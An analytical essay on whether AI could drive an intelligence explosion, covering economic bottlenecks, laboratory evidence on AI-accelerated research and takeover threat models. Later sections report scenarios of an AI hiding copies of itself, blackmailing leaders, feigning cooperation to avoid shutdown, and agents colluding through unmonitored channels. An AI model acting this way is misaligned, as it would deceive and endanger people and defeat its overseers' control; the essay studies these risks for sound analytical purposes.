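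- Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could.

Language models continue the sequence because they learn from what people have said and written to one another. Evans and colleagues expect people and AI agents to form a society whose intelligence is "growing like a city". They see an early sign of this in the debates inside reasoning models. They also warn that people who think only about a single giant mind may design policies to prevent something that will never exist.

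Better hardware did contribute to at least one of these leaps, since human brains are much larger than those of other great apes. After that, people had no way to enlarge their brains, so they could become more capable only by working together and building tools. AI developers can train a larger model as well as run more copies of an existing one. Human reliance on cooperation and tools is therefore weak evidence that machines must improve the same way.

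In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme objected that groups can also make people more stupid. Perhaps collective intelligence and collective stupidity now balance. If so, collective intelligence has brought civilisation to its present level of knowledge, and AI has learned from it, but neither people nor AI agents could get much further. Holme saw diminishing returns in science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with the number of scientists.

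Holme did not claim to know this, and pointed out that it relies on the same kind of analogy with human society that he was criticising. AI agents now resemble people in some ways because they learn from people. But companies may train future agents in ways that remove the resemblance, and then lessons from human societies would no longer apply. That possibility weakens both the case for a plural explosion and the case for collective stupidity. Holme also cautioned against trusting people who promise breakthroughs in which they have an interest. The essay's three authors all belong to a research team at Google, which is a good reason to check their evidence but does not show that they are wrong.

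### Moving the explosion is not denying it

Some writers who locate intelligence in civilisation expect an intelligence explosion there rather than in a single mind or project, though they can seem to reject one altogether. Evans and colleagues reject the idea of a single mind that outgrows the world, but still expect intelligence to become "radically more powerful". Hanson considers a runaway project very unlikely, yet thinks the whole economy might soon double every month.

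Vinding came close to this distinction when he reframed the question as one about the economy. He accepted that growth has sped up suddenly in the past, but doubted that it will happen again because of the recent trend in economic growth and computer hardware. That argument is different from the one based on the precedent of machines that help to build machines.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions the common assumption that a superintelligence with abilities in every field will arrive soon after AI systems take over AI research. He thinks AI can become good at solving problems in the wider world only by working on them there, which takes time. The important part of the process would then move from the laboratory to the economy, where many more people could see it. Growth could still be rapid once machines were at work throughout the economy.

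For people living through an explosion, the unit may matter less than the speed. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which would take today's economy 180 years. If a parliament took a year to debate a law, the conditions it was responding to would be long gone by the time it finished. Growth could also be uneven across the economy. Hanson noted that some places gained an advantage in earlier transitions by being first, and at this speed a country that started six months late would find that its rival had already grown 64-fold.

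## Bottlenecks: how much a faster part speeds up the whole

An economy that doubled every month would need twice as much of nearly everything each month, including electricity, computer chips and the machines that make them. Vinding expected hardware and energy to hold such growth back, while Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might still speed up AI research 50-fold. Both accepted that slow inputs hold back fast ones but disagreed about how much.

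### Room for improvement

If most machines and power stations already reach 15 to 40 percent of their maximum physical efficiency, as Vinding estimated, they can become at most 2.5 to 6.7 times as efficient. For example, a solar panel that turns 20 percent of sunlight into electricity can produce at most five times as much from the same light.

But people can also install more panels. The Earth receives several thousand times as much power from the Sun as humanity uses, so efficiency limits alone do not stop energy use from growing a great deal. Because of those limits, most of the growth would have to come from building things, which takes factories, materials and time.

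Software has much more room for improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Some parts of the process have little room for improvement. For example, if a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, better code can only double its speed. Vinding's percentages are therefore a good guide to engines and power stations, but a poor guide to how much AI running on existing chips could improve.

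### The arithmetic of a slow step

Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, and two of those years are a clinical trial that nobody can shorten. If AI makes the other eight years of work 10 times as fast, they take 0.8 years, and the whole project takes 2.8 years, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the trial would still take two years, so the project could never be more than 5 times as fast.

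Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / k)

where f is the share of the original time that stays the same and k is how many times faster the rest becomes. In the drug example, f is 0.2 and k is 10.

The law also provides a check on Yudkowsky's guesses. If thinking 1,000 times as fast makes research 50 times as fast, thinking must take up about 98 percent of research time. If computers 1,000 times as fast make research 5 times as fast, which is the most he thought likely, waiting for computers must take up about 80 percent. These shares add up to 178 percent, so the guesses cannot both be right if research is a fixed series of steps.

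They can both be right if researchers change how they work. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky expected researchers with faster minds to run less ambitious experiments, which would finish sooner and need less computing power. The researchers would in effect replace some computing with thought. Amdahl's law leaves out this possibility because it assumes every step remains necessary and takes as much work as before.

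### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If it is low, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and having more of one is little use without more of the other. If it is high, they are more like two brands of petrol. A common formula for output Y, with two equally weighted inputs a and b, is

Y = (½ a^ρ + ½ b^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

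When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of a × b. Suppose that a and b both start at 1, and then a rises to 1,000 while b stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after one input rises 1,000-fold | Limit if that input keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 2 | 266 times | None |

Amdahl's law is the case where the elasticity is 0.5. If half of the work stays as slow as before, overall speed can at most double. The scarce input sets a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1, but not when it is 1 or above.

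Yudkowsky's guesses fit an elasticity of 1. Raising 1,000 to the power of 0.57 gives about 50, and raising it to the power of 0.23 gives about 5. The exponents add to 0.80, which leaves 0.20 for everything else that research needs. His guesses are therefore consistent with each other, but he offered no measurements to support them. Vinding's argument is strongest if the elasticity is well below 1. If it is 1 or higher, more software agents would keep increasing output even without more hardware and energy, though each addition might achieve less than the last.

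### An economy of weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat the economy as a large set of necessary tasks. Machines and people can replace each other within a task, but doing more of one task cannot make up for failing to do another. The tasks people still do are the "weak links" that hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

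They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of all spending, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks which someone could do remotely with a computer make up about a third. The gains in total output would be:

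| Tasks done infinitely well | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (one third) | 14% | 50% | 238% |

At 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. As in Vinding's IQ example, this assumes everything else stays the same, so it leaves out what the extra thinking might achieve later, such as inventing machines to do the remaining two thirds of the work.

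Jones and Tonetti have some evidence for a low elasticity. An analysis of many earlier studies put the average elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, although more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. The share of American business income that goes to computers has also fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, despite enormous growth in computing power. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would probably have spent a growing share on them. But for most of that period computers could not write a report or plan an experiment, and an AI that can do both might replace people much more easily.

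### Getting round a scarce input

Yudkowsky argued that "smart agents will try to deliberately bypass" bottlenecks. He thought this was why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. His extreme example was a machine that could design its own proteins and use them to build whatever molecular machinery physics allows. It would hardly need the rest of the economy. But the example assumes the machine can already turn a design into a working factory, and Vinding's doubts are mostly about that step.

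History gives Yudkowsky's general point some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept doing only the tasks they did in 1950. The weak links would soon have limited the gains from better machines for the same tasks. Most growth came from giving machines more tasks, at which they then improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did. These figures are uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when.

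They also point out that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is higher when firms can change which tasks they automate. So an input that cannot be replaced this year may be replaceable in twenty years, and how long this takes matters as much as whether it can happen.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private economy, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Income cannot actually become infinite, so this result only means that growth would be extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it.

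It also requires machines to take over every task. With an elasticity of 0.3, if machines did 95 percent of tasks infinitely well and people did the other 5 percent, the economy would produce only about 3.6 times as much as before. After that, it would grow only as fast as people got better at their remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. A blogger at Bayesian Investor (2026) who had heard Jones speak gave the fastest scenario as 13 percent growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026) writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two camps differ largely because economists treat weak links as serious constraints on growth.

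For AI research, the most important elasticity is probably the one between researchers, human or artificial, and the computing power they use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to estimate it, which they describe as inconclusive. Experiments clearly matter, since OpenAI used an estimated 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for them and only 10 percent for the final training of its models.

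Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they become useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used in training. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. There is evidence that past algorithms helped large models more than small ones, as this formula implies. But perhaps developers looked for algorithms that suit large models only because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

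Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more. Companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would help very little but doubling both would help a lot, the elasticity of substitution between them is low.

### When growth feeds on itself

So far, each example has started with one large improvement. An explosion requires improvements that make later improvements come faster. To find out when this happens, Cunningham and colleagues begin with a model of innovation by Charles Jones. It relates the pace of new improvements in a technology to how advanced the technology already is. Suppose the technology becomes twice as good while the number of researchers stays the same. Three things can happen:

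- If the pace of improvement less than doubles, the percentage growth rate falls and progress gradually slows.
- If the pace exactly doubles, the technology keeps growing at the same percentage rate.
- If the pace more than doubles, the growth rate itself rises, and progress accelerates.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the pace has less than doubled because new ideas get harder to find. Growth has stayed steady only because companies and governments have paid for more and more research. AI adds another loop, since better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can help find still better algorithms. Acceleration then requires

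own effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

where each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent change. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes the next improvements come 0.4 percent faster by itself. It also makes AI 1 percent more capable, which speeds up research by another 0.7 percent. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates even with no extra people or chips.

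The condition is simpler if AI does all the research and algorithms that are twice as efficient provide twice as much research effort. Progress then accelerates if doubling research effort eventually more than doubles algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each been roughly tripling every year, which puts the return almost exactly at this threshold. A small error in either estimate would change the answer. The calculation also relies on years when companies were buying many more chips, and returns could be lower without those extra chips.

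According to Jones and Tonetti, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but emphasised that bottlenecks might prevent it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says the outcome depends on whether self-improvement outweighs diminishing returns.

### Three loops and three units

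Whether an input is a bottleneck depends on where one draws the boundary. The research organisation Forethought distinguished three possible explosions in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

- **Software:** AI improves algorithms and training methods, but runs on the same chips.
- **Chip technology:** AI also designs better chips.
- **Full production:** AI and robots also make the chips and build the factories and power stations they need.

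These loops correspond roughly to three units: a laboratory, a laboratory plus the chip industry, and most of the industrial economy. Vinding's bottlenecks, hardware and energy, lie outside the software loop. They could stop it if the elasticity is low, but a software explosion could still make large gains first if algorithms have enough room to improve. In the full-production loop, AI also increases the supply of hardware and energy, so what matters is how quickly it can build them. Cunningham and colleagues add that such a loop can exist even if AI builds nothing itself, because a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips.

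Larger loops generally take longer to complete. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, analyses this with a number like the one that epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is 1.5, each gain in research ability leads to a gain 1.5 times as large in the next development cycle. If it is below 1, the gains get smaller and die out. Three things determine the number:

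R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much better AI raises research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of this benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. (Burtsev's σ is not the elasticity of substitution.) If a is 2, σ is 1 and only 40 percent of the benefit survives, R is 0.8. If faster reviewers raised that share to 60 percent, R would rise to 1.2 without the AI becoming more capable.

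With R at 1.5, a six-month cycle can multiply a gain by at most 2.25 in a year. If the cycle includes building a chip factory and takes three years, the yearly maximum is about 1.14. Faster research raises this maximum only if it shortens the whole cycle.

Burtsev's analysis also shows why measuring one laboratory can be misleading. Suppose that when either of two laboratories improves by 1 unit, it gains another 0.7 in the next cycle, and the other gains 0.5 by copying it or using its tools. Measured separately, each has an R of 0.7, so its gains should die out. But if both improve by 1 unit, each gains 0.7 from its own work and 0.5 from the other's, or 1.2 in total, so together they amplify improvements.

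R can therefore depend on how freely laboratories share ideas as well as on how good their AI is. It can also fall again as a field gets harder, so an explosion might stop well short of any physical limit. Burtsev chose his numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has yet measured R for a real laboratory or for the industry.

### What the laboratories report

Much of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from AI companies. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before it previewed its coding tool Claude Code. It also reported that code per person had risen 8-fold.

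The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than the share of engineers' time it saves. Suppose engineers used to spend 40 percent of their time writing code, and Claude now does 80 percent of that writing. This saves 32 percent of their time, which makes them about 1.5 times as fast. Engineers may also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write before. The wider software industry has seen much larger gains in code than in finished products.

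Estimates of AI's effect on people's productivity vary widely. Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, reported that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Neither survey measured output directly, and people can be wrong about how much a tool helps them. An influential 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI made them less productive, though they were using much weaker models.

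OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from about $150 in June to roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it does not measure how much faster researchers make discoveries.

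The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives a more direct measure. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500, though it considers this cost estimate very uncertain. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000, which would buy an improvement of about 4 percent at the human rate. So far, AI agents have made only small contributions.

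Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Observers have noted that agents can contribute to research by themselves but still find only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If so, each new model may bring a burst of easy improvements before progress slows, unless it can also make harder improvements than the last model could.

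### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combined some of these figures in a rough test of whether AI progress is already accelerating by itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 1 point more than Opus 4.7 on this index. If the return to research is 1, and a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points, acceleration requires each point to raise research effort by at least 15 percent (1 / 0.065 ≈ 15).

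Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. If AI now makes them 4 times as productive, their productivity has risen by an average of about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them nearly 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

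The true figure may well be lower than 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold gain is very likely an overestimate, and researchers are only one input to research. One estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. At that share, making researchers 4 times as fast raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 1, and 1.3-fold if it is 0.5. The gain per point is then 2 to 3 percent.

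But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of 10 times. Using 10 times, with the same growth in research effort, lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so the optimistic 9 percent would be enough. An average over 16 points would also hide any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising.

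The test is therefore some evidence that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but it cannot show how far off such acceleration is. In a short note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose". They found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

People still do some of the work that would have to speed up. Axios reported in August 2026 that they choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Opposition can also be a bottleneck. Local protests led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and better algorithms do not make towns more willing to accept data centres.

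Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can easily check, but slowly at running a hospital. Total output would then rise much less than the best AI scores suggest.

Slow inputs offer less protection when someone wants to do harm. Jones (2026) pointed out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging a single link can do a lot of harm. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if the same AI would add only a few percent to the world's output.

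## When part of the whole could act against the rest

A hacker and the bank they rob both belong to civilisation, so we cannot tell from civilisation's total ability which of them will end up with the money. The same is true of people and machines if their goals come to differ, because the total includes both.

Lukas Gloor measured the ability of agents because part of a whole could act against the rest. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he expected that whoever has the highest "comparative goal-achieving ability" will shape the future. When two agents want incompatible things, the outcome depends on their relative ability. Gloor's argument also covers AI spread over several interacting systems.

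Gloor also explained why a machine might turn against people without hating them. Suppose a company builds a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to minimise spam. People could switch it off or keep sending spam, so the AI concludes that the safest plan is to take control of the planet and kill anyone who might stop it. Staying switched on and gaining resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Gloor imagined such an AI hiding copies of itself on computers around the world, making money by trading or fraud, and blackmailing leaders with stolen documents. It might also send a laboratory instructions for making a deadly virus without telling the staff what it was.

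Vinding thought that trying to take over the world would be a very bad way to reduce spam. He also doubted that engineers could make all of such a system's abilities serve one goal, since even human minds consist of competing drives. His main reply was that others could use the same strategies, and that people could build specialised machines to overpower one that went rogue. But this defence works only if the other machines side with humans.

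### The same total with a different balance

When Vinding compared a single powerful machine with the human-machine civilisation, he counted all the other machines on the human side. We can test this with the earlier example, in which people alone can produce 10 units, machines alone can produce 30, and both together can produce 100. Suppose machines improve until they could produce 95 without people, while the other two figures stay the same:

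| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People and machines together | 100 | 100 |
| People alone | 10 | 10 |
| Machines alone | 30 | 95 |
| Lost to people if the two sides split | 90 | 90 |
| Lost to machines if the two sides split | 70 | 5 |

At first, people and machines both have a strong reason to keep working together, but later only people do. Machines could then leave and lose almost nothing, so people would have little to bargain with. Someone who measured only the combined ability of both would not notice any change.

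Even the separate figures don't show who would win a fight, because they measure what each side could produce if the other left peacefully. If a few people could shut down the power stations, they might defeat machines that would otherwise produce 95, and a few machines that controlled the stations might defeat everyone else. To predict the winner, we would need to know what each side controls, what it can damage and how fast it can act.

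Most machines also work for whoever controls them, even against their owners. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet reprogrammed the equipment that ran Iran's uranium centrifuges, making them spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings.

Suppose there are ten equally capable groups of machines, and one group turns against people. If the other nine keep working for people, Vinding is right that that group has little chance of succeeding. But if all ten share a software flaw, people may have no capable machines left. His premise is most likely to hold when machines differ from each other and people can keep control of them during an attack.

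### Can machines do without people?

Vinding also argued that any machine would depend on infrastructure that other people and machines build and run. Gloor had written, following I. J. Good, that the first ultraintelligent machine could develop all further technologies on its own. Vinding asked what "on its own" meant, since the machine would have almost nothing to work with without the existing mines and factories. To use them, it would have to take them over without destroying their productivity. He found it implausible that the machine could do this or manage without them.

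Conquerors have sometimes ruled people whose work they needed. After Germany occupied the Czech lands in 1939, the Škoda works there went on making weapons, now for the German army. The occupiers' need for Czech workers did not give those workers control of the country. A machine that needed engineers might likewise pay, deceive or threaten them. So a machine's dependence on people is a good reason to think it would not kill everyone while it still needed them, but a weaker reason to think it could not rule them. However, the Germans had an army to enforce their orders, and a machine would need something similar.

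How long the dependence will last is also uncertain. Vinding pointed out that computers, unlike animal bodies, which repair themselves, rely for repairs on tools and people across the whole economy. He saw little reason for this to change, because nobody has much incentive to build self-repairing computers.

He may be right about individual computers, but a population of machines could maintain itself even if none of its members could. If some robots replaced faulty chips while others made the chips and ran the mines and power stations, machines would no longer need people. This could happen without anyone aiming for it, because each company wants to reduce its own wage bill. Gloor expected that an AI could build up its own infrastructure more easily as the economy became more automated.

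In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky described a faster route, in which a machine that designs its own molecular machinery goes on to build self-copying von Neumann machines. Chollet had objected that software is only one part of a larger economy. Yudkowsky compared this to doubting that a "superchimp" could expand its economy faster than the forest produces food for chimpanzees. Humans escaped that limit by learning to farm, but it took them a very long time, and they had hands to do the work. The comparison shows that a species can outgrow what its surroundings supply, but not that a machine could do so before anyone noticed.

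A machine that expected to become independent of people would also have a reason to wait before rebelling. Gloor thought that an AI might pretend to cooperate if it expected people to discover a rebellion and shut it down. If so, years of good behaviour while it depended on people would be weak evidence about what it would do once it no longer needed them.

Vinding's figure of one in a thousand, the most he thought Gloor's reasoning could support, has to account for this. He later illustrated their disagreement by treating Gloor's argument as a chain of eight steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. The probabilities he attributed to Gloor ranged from 93 to 99 percent and gave about 77 percent for the whole chain, while his own ranged from 1 to 40 percent and gave about 4 in 100 million. He said he had picked the exact numbers more or less at random.

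With enough steps, this method can make almost any outcome look unlikely, and it leaves out other ways of reaching the same outcome. Vinding also calculated that if every step has a probability of 75 percent, the whole chain has a probability of about 10 percent. He did not think this would justify putting Gloor's scenario ahead of all others. But even a 10 percent chance of losing control of the future would be far higher than the risks people accept from aircraft or power stations.

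### One machine, many copies or a network

Vinding was mostly concerned with a single machine, but software is easy to copy. Gloor imagined engineers copying the mind of an outstanding AI scientist onto a computer, then running a hundred copies as a research team that did years of work in weeks.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He argued that so many copies could defeat humanity even if none was more intelligent than a person. Three hundred million copies would equal only about 4 percent of the world's population, but they would greatly outnumber the few million people who work in computer security.

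Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a similar population in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Its millions of copies would each be more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expected slow experiments, laws and other bottlenecks to limit what they could do at first.

A population is dangerous in the way Karnofsky feared only if its members act together. Copies of one model might serve rival companies and follow opposite instructions. But if training left the original with a hidden goal, every copy would have it too. They might then cooperate much better than the AI agents of 2025 did, and if so, Yudkowsky's view that a hundred coherent agents are as dangerous as one would apply to them.

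The machines need not be copies, or even very capable individually. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, each with limited skills, that pass on the tasks they cannot do. Businesses have a reason to build such networks, because a cheap specialist is often good enough for a job that would be expensive to give to the most powerful model. The agents might also coordinate better than people, since they can exchange information quickly and a single coordinator can deal with each of them without layers of managers.

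Such a network might become generally capable without anyone noticing. Companies usually test one model at a time, and each model might pass. A better program for assigning tasks could then suddenly raise the network's ability, even though no agent in it had changed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for lasting clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

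People could be part of the network too. If it set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. A courier who gets all her instructions from such a network would belong to the human-machine system but would not decide what it does. So a system that includes people may still act against their interests.

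The same paper suggests that a network may be easier to govern than one very capable machine. Regulators could observe and restrict the messages and payments between agents, whereas it is hard to work out what happens inside a large model. This advantage disappears if the agents communicate through channels that nobody monitors. They may also be able to coordinate without communicating, since pricing programs can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, therefore calls for safeguards that can detect dangerous abilities in both single systems and networks.

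### People would have machines too

Even a large population of machines would face people who had machines of their own. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) includes this among its objections to the usual argument for catastrophic risk. An AI that made pictures would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as the most advanced agents, those agents may never be far ahead of people on important tasks.

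Grace thought an agent might still have some advantages. It can choose every step with the final goal in mind, and it can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. Someone good at mental arithmetic may find cheaper groceries, because most shoppers won't take out a calculator for each item, but people do use one when they buy a house. She therefore expected agents to do best at brief, fast tasks and to have a smaller advantage in large projects such as advanced science. Agents could still be dangerous on her account, since a cyberattack can consist of many brief, fast tasks.

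She also questioned how much power a single very capable mind would have. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the oceans. A machine twice as intelligent as any human would not get technology twice as good, because it would buy from the same shops as everyone else. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

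This is a strong objection to the idea that a slightly superhuman machine could quickly outdo humanity in weapons research, but it does not apply to hundreds of millions of copies of that machine. Grace accepted that the total amount of thinking that machines do is probably what matters. All AI systems together probably could not take over the world if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations. However, only the thinking they directed at their own goals would help them take over, and much of their thinking might go into the work people had given them.

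Machines might also lack things that people use to gain power, such as money, legal rights and allies. By default, the income from their work would go to their owners. Employers might avoid the machines because nobody could be sure what goals they had. Grace concluded that catastrophe was a reasonable concern but did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that a slight change to the argument closes most of these gaps. They expected people to keep building more capable machines until some could take control from humanity, so the first superhuman machine did not need to be dangerous. People want to do very difficult things, such as preventing all diseases, and competition makes other goals harder. For example, if one party uses AI to win an election, the other party needs an even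 better AI to beat it.

Jenner and Treutlein also dealt with AI that only gives advice. If people carry out its plans, they and the AI together form a system that pursues a goal, and the argument applies to that system. Giving people better tools is therefore not always a safeguard. For example, if a government follows a plan for ending a disease without understanding every step, the plan could have catastrophic side effects even though no machine acted by itself.

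A commenter answered that the ability a machine would need to take over is not fixed, because people will learn more about controlling machines and can use some of them to restrain others. A modern soldier could defeat far more people than one with a sword could, but still cannot seize a country alone. A coup needs many soldiers who trust each other, and coups often fail because that trust is missing. On this view, the risk of a takeover depends largely on whether AI systems would conspire with each other, and training them to be more cooperative could raise or lower that risk.

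One of the two authors agreed that conspiracy was an important issue, but thought people could lose control without it. Even if machines obeyed the law and people legally owned everything, people might find it harder and harder to get what they wanted.

### Treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more optimistic account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because after a method is invented, other people have to turn it into products and organisations have to change how they work. They expect adoption to be especially slow in areas where mistakes can kill, such as medicine.

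Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. People have become more powerful by improving their tools rather than their brains, and AI can be another such tool. They argue that a capable machine would not automatically be powerful, because people would decide what it was allowed to do. They expect organisations to try a system in less important jobs before trusting it with dangerous ones. People could then keep control by monitoring it, limiting its permissions and building in automatic ways to stop it, even if nobody could guarantee that its goals were good.

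This is a useful correction to arguments that infer what a machine will do in the world directly from what it can do in a test. But it relies on organisations being careful under pressure. A company whose rival has given its agents access to customer accounts may give its own agents the same access before it has finished testing them. Trials in less important jobs would also fail to expose a machine that was only pretending to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem for developers to solve during development and after release. They may be right, but then safety depends on solving it before organisations hand over much power, so the speed of adoption is crucial.

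### When the whole gains and people lose influence

People could also lose control even if no machine rebels or deceives anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI takes over these roles, the institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

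Suppose a government collects 60 units of revenue a year, 50 of them from taxes on wages. A general strike could soon force it to respond to workers' demands. Later, automation raises its revenue to 600 units, of which only 10 come from taxes on wages. The country is far richer and its constitution has not changed, but a strike would now cost the government less than 2 percent of its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and can neglect their citizens.

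A loss of human influence in one area would probably make losses in others more likely. A company that no longer needs many workers can use its profits to lobby for laws that favour automation. AI-generated media can then persuade voters that those laws are good for them. Each decision may look sensible to the people who make it, since a firm that keeps paying workers to do what a machine does more cheaply may go bankrupt.

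In this scenario, civilisation becomes better at achieving goals but achieves fewer of the goals people have. It has stopped serving most of its human members, so Vinding's question about whether one machine could overpower civilisation does not arise.

The argument is weaker where people have power that does not come from their work. Most pensioners in rich democracies no longer have jobs, but they have considerable political influence because they vote. People who own shares in automated companies would also keep an income. But workers have reason to protect pensioners, because they are related to them and expect to grow old themselves, and a machine would have neither reason. Votes and shares also have to give people power in practice. If officials cannot understand the systems they supervise, voters can replace the officials without changing much.

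People can also lose influence and still live better. They already deal with companies and governments that know far more than they do and sometimes exploit them, yet most would not choose to live in the Stone Age. But people today can still organise, strike or change the law when they are unhappy with these institutions. If they lost those powers, their welfare would depend on machines and institutions continuing to treat them well.

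### What each view recommends

Gloor had in mind an agent with stable goals, so he recommended work on the goals of AI systems and on precautions in case that work fails. Vinding agreed with most of Gloor's practical proposals, but thought other futures deserved attention too, such as one in which people colonise space with powerful tools and cause enormous suffering. He favoured promoting concern for suffering and for neglected beings, because this would help whether people or machines were in control.

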